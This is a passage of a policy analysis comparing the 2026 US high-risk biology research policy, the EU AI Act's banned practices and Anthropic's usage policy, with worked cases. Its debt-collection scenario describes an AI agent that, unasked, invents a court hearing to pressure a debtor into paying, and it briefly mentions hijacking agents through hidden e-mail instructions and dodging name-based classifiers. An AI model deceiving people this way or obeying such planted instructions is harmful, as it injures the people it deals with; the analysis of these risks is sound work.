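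### Work done on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern. It does apply to proposals to create such agents in a laboratory. A scientist could therefore use an AI agent to design a virus under a federal grant, and the restrictions would apply once the scientist proposed making it.

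This boundary is easy to apply and protects much useful modelling. It is well placed if making the organism is the hard part. But a good enough design may itself be an information hazard, and the policy counts information hazards as a possible harm when they come from laboratory research. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational work. Under the 2026 policy, the White House convenes a group to monitor developments in biology and AI, so the drafters seem to have considered the exclusion provisional.

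### Horsepox and tuberculosis under the three policies

In 2017 the public learned that virologists at the University of Alberta had recreated the horsepox virus using DNA from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists had not found in nature for decades. The team was working with an American drug company and hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated.

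None of the American policies would have applied to the horsepox project, because it took place in Canada with private money. If a federally funded American university had proposed it, the project would have met neither of the 2012 policy's two conditions. The policy's list of agents included smallpox but not horsepox, and recreating an extinct agent counted only if the agent was listed. Horsepox wasn't on the longer 2024 list either, and Category 2 of that policy covered extinct pathogens only if they were likely to spread widely among people, which horsepox probably was not. The 2026 policy covers the recreation of any extinct agent, but reviewers would still have to find that the project could have serious consequences. They could do so by treating the published method as an information hazard.

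The suspended tuberculosis projects show the opposite problem. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and doctors need to know how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs. A study that produces resistant bacteria for this purpose would have been outside the 2012 policy, because the bacterium was not one of the 15 listed agents. The 2024 guidance had a longer list, but the bacterium was not on it, and drug resistance was not a Category 2 outcome. The study clearly meets the outcome test in the 2026 policy.

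| Project | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating horsepox | Not covered | Probably not covered | Review or ban, if reviewers think it could cause serious harm |
| Making tuberculosis resist a drug | Not covered | Not covered | Review or ban, if reviewers think it could cause serious harm |
| Making bird flu spread between mammals | Covered | Covered | Very probably banned |

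The details of the tuberculosis study determine whether it belongs under the ban. An escaped strain that resisted every good drug would be very dangerous, but patients already carry many resistant strains, so a laboratory that studies a known form of resistance adds little risk. NIH suspended projects before anyone had completed the kind of review planned under the new policy, so the suspensions are better evidence of how broadly the order was worded than of how dangerous each project was.

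The 2026 policy can cover both horsepox and tuberculosis because it applies regardless of the pathogen's name. Only the consequences test can separate the two, and the policy's wording gives the least guidance on that test. A narrower fix would have added close relatives of listed agents where the results could carry over to the listed one. That would have covered horsepox but not tuberculosis. It would also have missed mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, because no list of existing pathogens could have named them. A footnote in the 2026 policy expressly includes them.

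A list of forbidden uses for AI agents involves the same choice between naming pathogens and judging consequences. A classifier can detect the names of 15 pathogens far more reliably than it can predict whether an experiment would harm society, but a user can get around a list of names by asking about a related pathogen that isn't on it.

### The dispute over the 2026 wording

Officials defend the new approach mainly by arguing that lists miss some high-risk research. HHS, the federal health department, says the policy focuses on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it a "paradigm shift" in oversight. The horsepox case supports their argument, because two successive lists would have missed the project even though its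 relevance to smallpox was obvious.

The officials' claims about clarity are much weaker. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as turning several "complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". It is a single standard, but deciding whether a risk is "substantial" takes far more judgement than it took to check whether a pathogen was on a list of 15.

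Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, was less sure about this one. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an excerpt from a report in *Science*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The wording would let an optimistic researcher decide that almost no experiment carries a substantial risk, and with few audits nobody might object. It would also let a nervous university lawyer stop a harmless study because somebody could imagine a bad outcome. Lipsitch wants stricter control of this research, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain the criticism.

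In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, went further and called the policy "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. The claim about intent is hard to support from the text, since officials say they want to preserve vaccine development and most other research. But the policy could still discourage research unintentionally, because vague wording combined with a five-year loss of funding gives researchers good reason to choose safer subjects. Nobody will count the ideas they drop, just as nobody counts abandoned exports.

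ASM (2026) supports a robust oversight process but objects that the line between dangerous and potential research is "ambiguous as written". It also argues that the broad definitions and high penalties will hold back preparation for outbreaks. ASM represents many of the scientists who would lose funding, so its predictions call for some caution, but it is right that the line is ambiguous, because the policy never defines "substantial risk". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the pressure on other countries to meet American standards but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning useful work.

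Agencies could settle part of this dispute without rewriting the policy or making a list of pathogens. The 2014 rules for universities came with a companion guide and case studies that showed how to analyse a project. New case studies could show whether the policy covers the 15% experiment or a typical tuberculosis study. Agencies could also bring back the 2024 practice of describing research that normally falls outside the rules.

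### What has taken effect

The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. Its deadlines run from "issuance", which ASPR dates to 20 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release instead, which puts the deadlines eight days later.

| Required step | Time allowed | Counted from 20 July | Counted from 28 July |
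|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies create the review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Funding agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Universities set up their review committees | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) said the policy would take effect in mid-November. This date matches the 120-day deadline counted from 20 July, but that deadline is for issuing guidance, not for the whole policy to take effect. The policy's opening section adds to the confusion by giving departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance, whereas NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure.

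The new policy immediately replaced the 2024 policy and its predecessors on paper. It stated the funding ban but left the procedures for telling banned research from permitted research to be issued later. Meanwhile, the suspension from the 2025 order stayed in force, and NIH confirmed on 28 July that the projects it had identified were still paused. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist, so a missed deadline prolongs it. Officials had already replaced the 2024 policy more than ten months late.

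## The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists uses of AI that are banned outright. Some of its entries also contain a test of consequences, like the one that replaced a list of pathogens in the American biology policy of 2026. To punish manipulation, for example, an authority must show a forbidden technique and either significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

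The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and two more since 2 December 2026. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any of these bans. The table summarises the first eight bans using the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and the last two using the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

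| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
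| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases | Only by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Except for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality | Except for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
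| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Except for certain searches and serious threats |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Except with that person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Except where national law provides a defence, as for police work |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act bans uses of technology rather than technology itself. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Nearly every entry on the list bans both supply and use, but the entry on live biometric identification bans only use.

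### Manipulation, condition by condition

The manipulation entry has four conditions, and a practice must meet all of them.

| Condition | What it leaves out | What an authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Open persuasion, such as a genuine discount | What the system did and, at least for manipulation, that it was purposeful |
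| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Tricks that hardly influence anyone | A plan to change behaviour, or evidence that it changed |
| People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and decide differently | Customers who would have bought anyway | What people would have decided otherwise |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Small overpayments and wasted time | How serious the harm is and how the decision leads to it |

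Each condition excludes some harmless conduct from the entry but also gives the company another point to dispute. If an authority had an independent 80% chance of proving each of the four conditions, it would prove all of them only 41% of the time.

The drafters made the prohibition easier to enforce by including alternatives. An authority can rely on a technique's effect without proving that anyone planned it, and it can act before harm occurs if harm is reasonably likely. According to the Act's recitals, or introductory notes, the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm.

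The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to software. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word brings the criminal-law idea of a guilty mind into a rule about statistical systems. The paper proposes examining instead what outputs a particular configuration produced and who configured it. That would suit agents better, since their operators can examine what an agent wrote but not what it intended. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques or only to manipulative ones. If it applies only to manipulative ones, an agent that tells lies nobody planned would meet the first condition.

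### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The ban on emotion recognition has simpler conditions. An authority must show that a system infers the emotions of people in a workplace or an educational institution, but it doesn't have to prove harm or intent. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or voice. On the usual reading, this definition also limits the ban, so software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of their e-mails falls outside it.

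The entry on emotion recognition bans it in workplaces and schools, where people depend on those who monitor them and can't easily refuse. It uses the place as a substitute for a harmful purpose, which sometimes gives the wrong result. The entry may stop a trainee teacher from getting useful feedback on how nervous they sound in class, but it doesn't stop a shop from inferring customers' emotions from their faces. The European Commission classifies emotion recognition systems outside the ban as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, but the European Union has postponed those requirements until December 2027. Until then, the shop only has to follow data protection law and other existing rules.

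The exception depends on why an organization uses the system. An inspector can look for the reason in the purchase documents, the settings and the list of people who receive the results. If a company says it bought the software to detect medical emergencies but sends the scores to managers who decide on promotions, the medical reason is hard to believe.

A provider has much less information. The European Commission accepts that a company selling a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer uses it at work, or whether an exception applies. The provider can forbid the use in its contract and give customers clear instructions. If it learns that a deployer is breaking the rule, it should act. Where appropriate, it may also need to check that customers comply, but this must not become "general monitoring" of everything they do. The American export rules discourage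 companies from deliberately avoiding knowledge, whereas the European guidance also limits how much they should try to find out.

### What the guidelines settle

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans began to apply. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports that versions in all the EU's official languages followed on 29 July. Member states had until 2 August to designate the authorities that would enforce the bans, so for the first six months companies had to obey rules that some countries had not yet assigned anyone to enforce.

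Many of the European Commission's examples show that the same technology can be banned in one use and allowed in another. An employer that uses software to read its staff's emotions breaks the ban even if the provider's contract forbids this use. An autistic person may use similar software privately to understand other people, because the deployer's duties do not apply to personal, non-professional activity. A developer may experiment with manipulative techniques before releasing a product, and scientists may study how people react to subliminal messages, but a company may not use the same techniques in a consumer product if they are likely to cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, the bans also do not cover lawful persuasion, crime predictions about places rather than people, or predictions about companies.

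The Act's research exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A municipality that wants to test live facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival must therefore follow the Act's rules for such systems or use one of the Act's special testing schemes.

The guidelines also recommend reading the bans narrowly, on the grounds that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines in the Act. This favours the company in doubtful cases. A narrow reading also leaves out some practices that Article 5 should cover, although consumer, data protection and criminal law may still forbid them.

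The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively, and the Commission calls its own examples "merely indicative" because each case needs a separate assessment. National authorities should draw on the guidelines so that they treat similar cases alike. A company that relied on an example could still lose in court, though it would have a good argument for a smaller fine. In the United States, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security both writes and interprets the export rules, so exporters can ask it what a rule means.

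### How the list grew in 2026

The Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Article 5 needs changing. The Commission cannot add an entry itself, because any change requires legislation from the Parliament and the member states' governments. The original Act took more than three years to pass, from proposal in April 2021 to adoption in June 2024, so an annual review alone would not have kept the list current.

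The eight original entries did not cover "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude picture. These apps can do serious harm, but the manipulation entry doesn't apply because they do not manipulate the victim into making a decision. The Act required people to label deepfakes, but a label does little to help someone whose fake nude picture is already circulating.

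The gap closed fairly quickly because a suitable bill was already in progress. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a package to simplify the Act and postpone some of its requirements, and member states pressed for new bans on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the governments agreed on a text in May 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply. The process took just over a year, slightly longer than the United States took to close the gap NVIDIA used for its A800 chip.

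The European Union drafted these entries in much more detail than the older ones. The intimate-image ban covers realistic pictures, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has given explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, or apps that show customers wearing a new coat. Editing an existing intimate picture counts only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the picture or replacing its background does not count.

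The new text also sets different rules for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards might include filtering requests, training the model to refuse and responding to reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency therefore doesn't break the ban if its image generator unexpectedly depicts a human model undressed, but the generator's provider still has a reason to fix the problem.

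The recitals expressly allow legitimate testing of whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material, where national law provides a defence. They contain no equivalent exception for intimate images of adults, but a tester can work with a consenting volunteer.

Guidance was late again. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) announced draft guidelines the day the ban took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies will have no final version for at least the first five weeks.

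### An agent that negotiates with debtors

The Act doesn't define "AI agent." Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard this as a deliberate choice that spares legislators from updating definitions whenever the technology changes. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents still count as AI systems. It calls the bans on manipulation and exploitation "particularly relevant" to them and adds that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. The law firm ECIJA reported the confirmation in May 2026 in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*. But the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and its answer doesn't cover how to divide responsibility when an agent does something nobody planned.

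Suppose a debt collector buys a negotiating agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The collector instructs the agent to recover as much money as possible. Nobody instructs it to lie, but it tells debtors that they will face a court hearing tomorrow unless they pay today. One debtor believes this, pays with the rent money and is evicted.

The invented hearing is a deceptive technique. It led the debtor to make a payment they would not otherwise have made, and losing a home is significant harm. The collector's best defence is that nobody deceived the debtor "purposefully". An authority could avoid that argument by using the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which does not contain that word. It would then have to show that the agent exploited the debtor's economic situation, perhaps with records showing that the agent put more pressure on people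 who mentioned money trouble.

If the agent sold headphones instead, and a false claim about low stock made a customer overpay by €15, the harm would probably be too small for either entry to apply. Consumer law might still forbid the claim.

The debt collector is the easiest of the three companies to hold responsible. According to the European Commission, "use" includes misuse of a system, foreseeable or not, and a contract that forbids deception does not protect the deployer. The recitals make some allowance for distortion from outside the system and beyond the companies' control, but an agent's own tendency to invent deadlines is hardly an outside cause.

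The software firm may be responsible too. The Commission expects providers not to sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards where these are feasible and proportionate. The firm's responsibility would depend largely on its testing. If it ran 1,000 practice negotiations and the agent invented a hearing in 30 of them, the firm could not credibly call the behaviour unforeseeable. If careful testing had found nothing and the collector had then switched off a filter for false legal threats, the collector would bear most of the blame.

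The model's maker is probably not responsible under Article 5 if it supplied only the model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act treats a general-purpose model and the agent built on it as distinct, with separate duties for their providers, and Article 5 applies to AI systems. If the model's maker sold the finished agent itself, it would take the software firm's place. It would then be expected to forbid the banned practices in its terms, much as Anthropic's usage policy and other company lists already forbid deceptive and harmful uses.

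That difference also affects who enforces the ban. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. In the original example, a national authority could investigate both the software firm and the collector. If the model's maker had sold the agent, the AI Office would investigate the maker and a national authority would investigate the collector. The two could reach different conclusions from the same records.

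The drafters could have avoided some of this uncertainty by dividing responsibility in the manipulation entry as they later did for intimate images. The software firm would be liable if the lies were foreseeable and repeatable and it lacked adequate safeguards. The collector would be liable only if it had used the agent in order to deceive. This division would be fairer to a small deployer that cannot examine the model, but it would give a large debt collector less reason to read its agent's conversations.

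An outsider might also cause the deception, for example by hiding instructions in an e-mail that the agent reads. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's duties for deployers concern "narrowly defined forms of misuse" and do not require them to prepare for someone repurposing or hijacking an agent. The collector could then point to the recital about outside causes. But deployers already know about hidden instructions, so a court might well decide that the collector should have foreseen the attack. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin by listing everything an agent can do, the systems and data it can access, and the people it affects. This would at least show where a hijacked agent could do the most harm.

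### Loopholes and vague wording

Some critics want the list extended to close loopholes. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in or otherwise associated with such material. Only eight appeared in manipulated images still online, but 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. A gateway page generates no images itself, so the ban, which applies to AI systems, doesn't clearly cover it. *Targeted and Ignored* argues that the ban should cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

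The Commission has a partial answer to the problem of gateway pages. When the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. This may make the tools harder to find. But Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad, while the law's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

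Article 5 already covers some misuse of open-weight models. Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt it from the bans, and they apply to a business that deploys one to make intimate images of people without their consent. It is less clear whether they apply to private individuals, because the deployer's duties exclude personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission says criminal activity can never count as purely personal, so an individual's position depends on national law. The gap is widest in countries that punish people for sharing such images but not for making them. The original provider may also not be responsible for a model that someone else has retrained to remove its safeguards, since the provider is responsible only for what users can produce without significant technical changes.

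The exclusion for national security leaves a different gap. It depends on what a system is used for, so a private contractor can rely on it when working for an intelligence agency. If police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The distinction is sensible in principle, but an outsider can rarely check which purpose a particular search served.

Companies have mostly worried about vague wording. The marketing news site PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* warns that tools which predict a customer's emotional response and adjust an advertisement to it need careful evaluation because they could become manipulative. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, as well as manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, so an advertiser that makes true claims for an ordinary product has little to fear from this entry.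 Lenders, gambling companies and sellers of health products have more reason to worry, because their persuasive messages can lead to serious losses and the word "significant" sets no clear threshold for those losses.

The scholarly article *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that Article 5 has a "limited restrictive scope". Both criticisms can be right, because a condition such as significant harm may be hard for a company to assess in its own product and just as hard for an authority to prove. More guidance would at least help with the overlap between laws. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to manipulate users through the design of their interfaces, and the Future of Privacy Forum says that act's relationship to the AI Act's manipulation bans still needs clarification. A platform that puts a pushy sales agent on its website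 may have to satisfy both laws.

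## Anthropic's usage policy: a company's list for agents

A business that builds its sales agent on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, has to follow Anthropic's list of forbidden uses as well as the law. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including developers who build on Claude and their customers. Unlike the European ban on manipulation, most of its entries don't require proof of significant harm. Anthropic interprets and enforces the policy itself.

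The policy has three parts. The first contains 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to all users. The second permits certain high-risk uses on conditions such as human review. The third adds rules for particular products, including a short clause on agents.

### Open-ended headings

Each of the 15 sections has a command as its heading, such as "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", followed by the words "This includes using our products or services to" and a list. The heading is therefore the rule, and the listed items are examples of it. A catalog of the kind Parchomovsky and Stein described, such as "dog, cat, or another pet", also covers unnamed things, but only if they are similar to the named ones. Under Anthropic's wording, a customer who finds a new way to help design a weapon can't object that no item mentions it. Schauer observed that people may fairly assume a list allows whatever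 it leaves out, and "This includes" removes that assumption.

The phrase can also broaden a heading. One item in the weapons section forbids using Claude to modify biological agents "to adjust or optimize" properties such as their virulence or their resistance to medical countermeasures. A vaccine researcher who weakens a virus is adjusting its virulence. A careful reader could conclude that the heading limits the item, since weakening a virus is not weapons work, or that "includes" makes everything on the list count as weapons work, whatever people would normally call it. The item is as broad as the American biology policy of 2026 but has no test of consequences to narrow it, and the weapons section contains no exceptions for research.

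The broadest entry forbids users to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". This makes it unnecessary to list every crime, and the entry changes whenever the law does. But it also covers bad laws. A reporter who uses Claude to edit an article criticizing the government breaks the policy if their country punishes such criticism. "Your jurisdiction" is also unclear when somebody in Lisbon runs an agent that alters files on a server in Texas. The catch-all rules in American export law include a knowledge standard, but this entry has none, so a user who unwittingly breaks an obscure licensing rule breaks the policy too.

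### Authorisation, consent and exceptions

Six of the eight items in the section on computer systems apply only to unauthorised conduct, such as looking for vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". The other two, on malware and denial-of-service attacks, do not mention authorisation, but a closing paragraph states that the section "does not prohibit" lawful security research, testing or tool development if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme. A tester may therefore write malware to test a client's defences. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software would have caused much less trouble in 2013 if it had included a similar paragraph.

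The surveillance section forbids targeting or tracking people or their property "without that person's consent", and it too ends with a paragraph of exceptions. These include fraud checks that account holders have agreed to, aggregated analysis, content moderation and journalism, but only if the activities "are not used for the purposes prohibited above". Read literally, that condition cancels the exceptions, because a journalist needs an exception only for work the section would otherwise prohibit. The drafters probably meant to exclude people who use journalism as a pretext, but the paragraph on computer systems avoids this problem.

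Requiring consent also works badly for people who can't give it, such as missing children. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June of that year, expressly let police analyse data to find missing persons, including victims of human trafficking. The current text has no such exception, and it lists "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" among the forbidden kinds of tracking without consent.

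### Tools and profiles

Agents can write software that does harm weeks after the agent has finished, without further use of a model. The policy therefore forbids building certain tools as well as using Claude directly for the banned purpose. The surveillance section forbids work on the surveillance capabilities of tools "designed for the surveillance uses prohibited in this section". The section on deceptive campaigns has a similar item, which also forbids selling such tools or raising money for them.

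Like "specially designed" in export controls, "designed for" excludes ordinary tools that somebody could misuse, such as a web scraper. It also shares that phrase's weakness, because a program's design may not show how it will be used. An employer could use the same program to read staff messages with their agreement or secretly. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, advises that a feature evaluating individual employees' communications needs a sound basis in consent or law. A legal basis alone may not be enough. European data protection law sometimes lets a company process personal data without consent, but Anthropic's tracking entry mentions only consent.

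The clause on aggregating personal data is much more hedged. It forbids merging data from several sources into personal profiles that the user will sell, license or pass on to others, unless the people described know and agree. The ban applies only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". The policy already prohibits the use that the profile would serve, so the clause mainly adds a ban on assembling a profile for someone else to misuse. Without the final condition, however, it would have covered many ordinary business directories and background reports.

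### Permission with conditions

In 11 areas, including credit, housing, employment and medicine, the policy allows Claude to make recommendations about individuals only if a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation meaningfully reviews it and the individual is told that AI was involved. Where the law permits, the policy waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment still needs a reviewer. The waiver saves reviewers' time on the decisions least likely to hurt the claimant, and it is easy to apply because anyone can see whether the insurer paid in full.

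The rules on physical actions apply when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could injure someone, for example by moving through a shared space or administering a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment itself or from a controller "independent of model output". These are some of the best-drafted entries in the policy, because an inspector can check them without knowing the user's intentions, for example by unplugging a network cable.

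The policy makes users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply, including when the agents act through browsers and other connected systems. As Cornelißen points out, a customer can't excuse a breach by saying that the agent acted on its own initiative. The debt collector whose agent invented a court hearing might escape the European ban on manipulation because nobody deceived the debtor "purposefully". But the collector would still breach Anthropic's policy, which forbids abusive debt collection and holds the collector responsible for the agent's conduct whether or not anyone planned it.

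The clause makes no allowance for an agent that an outsider has hijacked through hidden instructions. It also doesn't divide responsibility between the software firm that built the agent and the collector that deployed it, because both are "users". This strictness would be hard to defend if the penalty were a €35 million fine, but it is more reasonable when the usual penalty is a warning or a closed account. Losing access could still ruin a small firm whose product runs on Claude.

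### Testing a client's network

A retail chain gives a security firm a letter authorising a test of its network. The firm's agent scans the network, finds an outdated server, obtains administrator rights and writes a program that gets past the antivirus software. The exception for authorised testing covers all these steps, although Anthropic's automatic safeguards may still block some of them unless the firm has applied for adjusted access.

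The letter may not cover everything the agent accesses. If the chain's website runs on rented servers, the chain operates the site but another company owns the machines. The exception covers systems that the user operates, so the chain could test its own site. The security firm neither owns nor operates the site, so it needs permission from "the system owner". The chain's letter is enough if the system is the website, but a reader could take the system to be the servers, which would require a second letter from the hosting company. If the agent follows a connection into a supplier's computers, the firm breaches the policy on either reading.

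Many security tests also include a phishing exercise, in which the tester sends staff a fake e-mail to see who gives up a password. The policy's fraud section forbids generating content for "phishing" and "social engineering", and it doesn't mention authorisation. The exception for security testing begins with the words "This section", so it doesn't cover the fraud section. A strict reader would say the policy forbids an exercise that the client ordered. A more lenient reader would answer that the section's heading concerns fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, and nobody defrauds a client by doing what it asked. The lenient reading makes more sense, but it depends on the purpose of the rule. Fuller argued that this is true of even apparently clear cases. The drafters could remove the doubt by applying the exception to the whole policy.

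### Compiling public records on a named person

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect a named property developer's court judgments, property records, company filings and public social media posts, and arrange them by date. The policy forbids collecting "private information" without permission, but these records are public. The clause on profiles applies only if the user means to pass the file on and the file serves a prohibited use.

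Two items in the surveillance section are harder to apply. One forbids compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". This clearly covers a violent former partner looking for an address. It is less clear whether it covers a reporter who suspects the developer of bribing officials, because the developer could lose contracts and perhaps go to prison if the story is published. Most people would not think the drafters meant that kind of harm, but the item does not limit "harm" with a qualifier such as "unjustified".

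The other item forbids tracking people by monitoring their online activities or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". Monitoring could mean watching over a period, in which case a single search doesn't count. But the words about earlier data would be pointless if the item required continuing observation. Cornelißen leans towards this second view and treats searching stored logs or chat histories to follow individuals as equivalent to live tracking. Even so, a file covering ten years of court cases could count as following the developer or merely as describing them. A request to update the file every week would be much better evidence of monitoring than anything in the first request.

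The same search could also fall under the conditional rules. If the user is a landlord and the agent ranks applicants by what it finds, a qualified person must review the ranking and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. The agent would visit mostly the same websites for the landlord, the reporter and the former partner.

### Writing flight software for a drone

Code that keeps a crop-survey drone level and flies it between set points is not weapons software. The policy's rules on physical actions don't apply either if a qualified engineer reviews the code before it runs, since the policy expressly excludes code and waypoints that a qualified person has checked. If Claude steers the drone in flight and nobody approves its commands, the rules require someone to watch the drone and be able to stop it, and a separate controller to keep it within its permitted area.

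The weapons section forbids putting weapons on drones and developing software for the "operation of weapons or weapons functionalities of weapons systems", including targeting and fire control. If a manufacturer sells the same aircraft to farmers and to an army that fits it with bombs, the wording doesn't settle whether the ban covers the autopilot they share. "Weapons functionalities" could be read as aiming and firing but not flying, which would leave the autopilot outside the ban. But an armed drone is arguably a weapon, so flying it could count as "operation of weapons". The ban clearly does cover the autopilot of a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because flying is how it attacks.

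Some functions are ambiguous even when no military is involved. Software that keeps a camera pointed at a moving cyclist does much of what a targeting system does. An export official would ask what the manufacturer knew about its buyers, but Anthropic's policy sets no knowledge standard, so whether the policy forbids the software depends on how the company interprets the word "for". The company has ruled out one broad reading, since the policy doesn't "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A maker of armed drones may therefore still use Claude for its payroll. A government may also be able to negotiate different terms by contract.

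### How the wording changed

Anthropic rewrites its usage policy about once a year, though an AI company could do so in days. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions, which took effect in September 2023, on 6 and 26 June 2024, in September 2025 and in November 2026. Customers got 35 days' notice of the latest version.

| Subject | 6 June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
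|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans making, designing, marketing and distributing them | Names weapons delivery and the main weapons of mass destruction | Names weapon software, components and the arming of drones |
| Politics | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception, disruption and voter targeting | Drops the blanket ban on personalised targeting |
| Fake accounts and hidden sponsors | Rules in several sections | Rules in several sections | A dedicated section, with some overlap elsewhere |

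The weapons entry became more specific but in one respect narrower. The June 2024 text forbade users to "market, or distribute" weapons, so a licensed gun shop could not have used Claude to write an advertisement. The later wording, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* records as it stood before the November 2026 change, dropped both verbs and referred to people who "illegally acquire" weapons. It also named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version adds software and components.

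Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes changes to new patterns of misuse in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations over the previous year. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report relaying an article in The Verge, the company had found several attempts to use Claude to build guidance or control software for weapons. The older ban on designing weapons arguably covered those attempts already, so naming the software mostly takes away a customer's argument that code is not a weapon.

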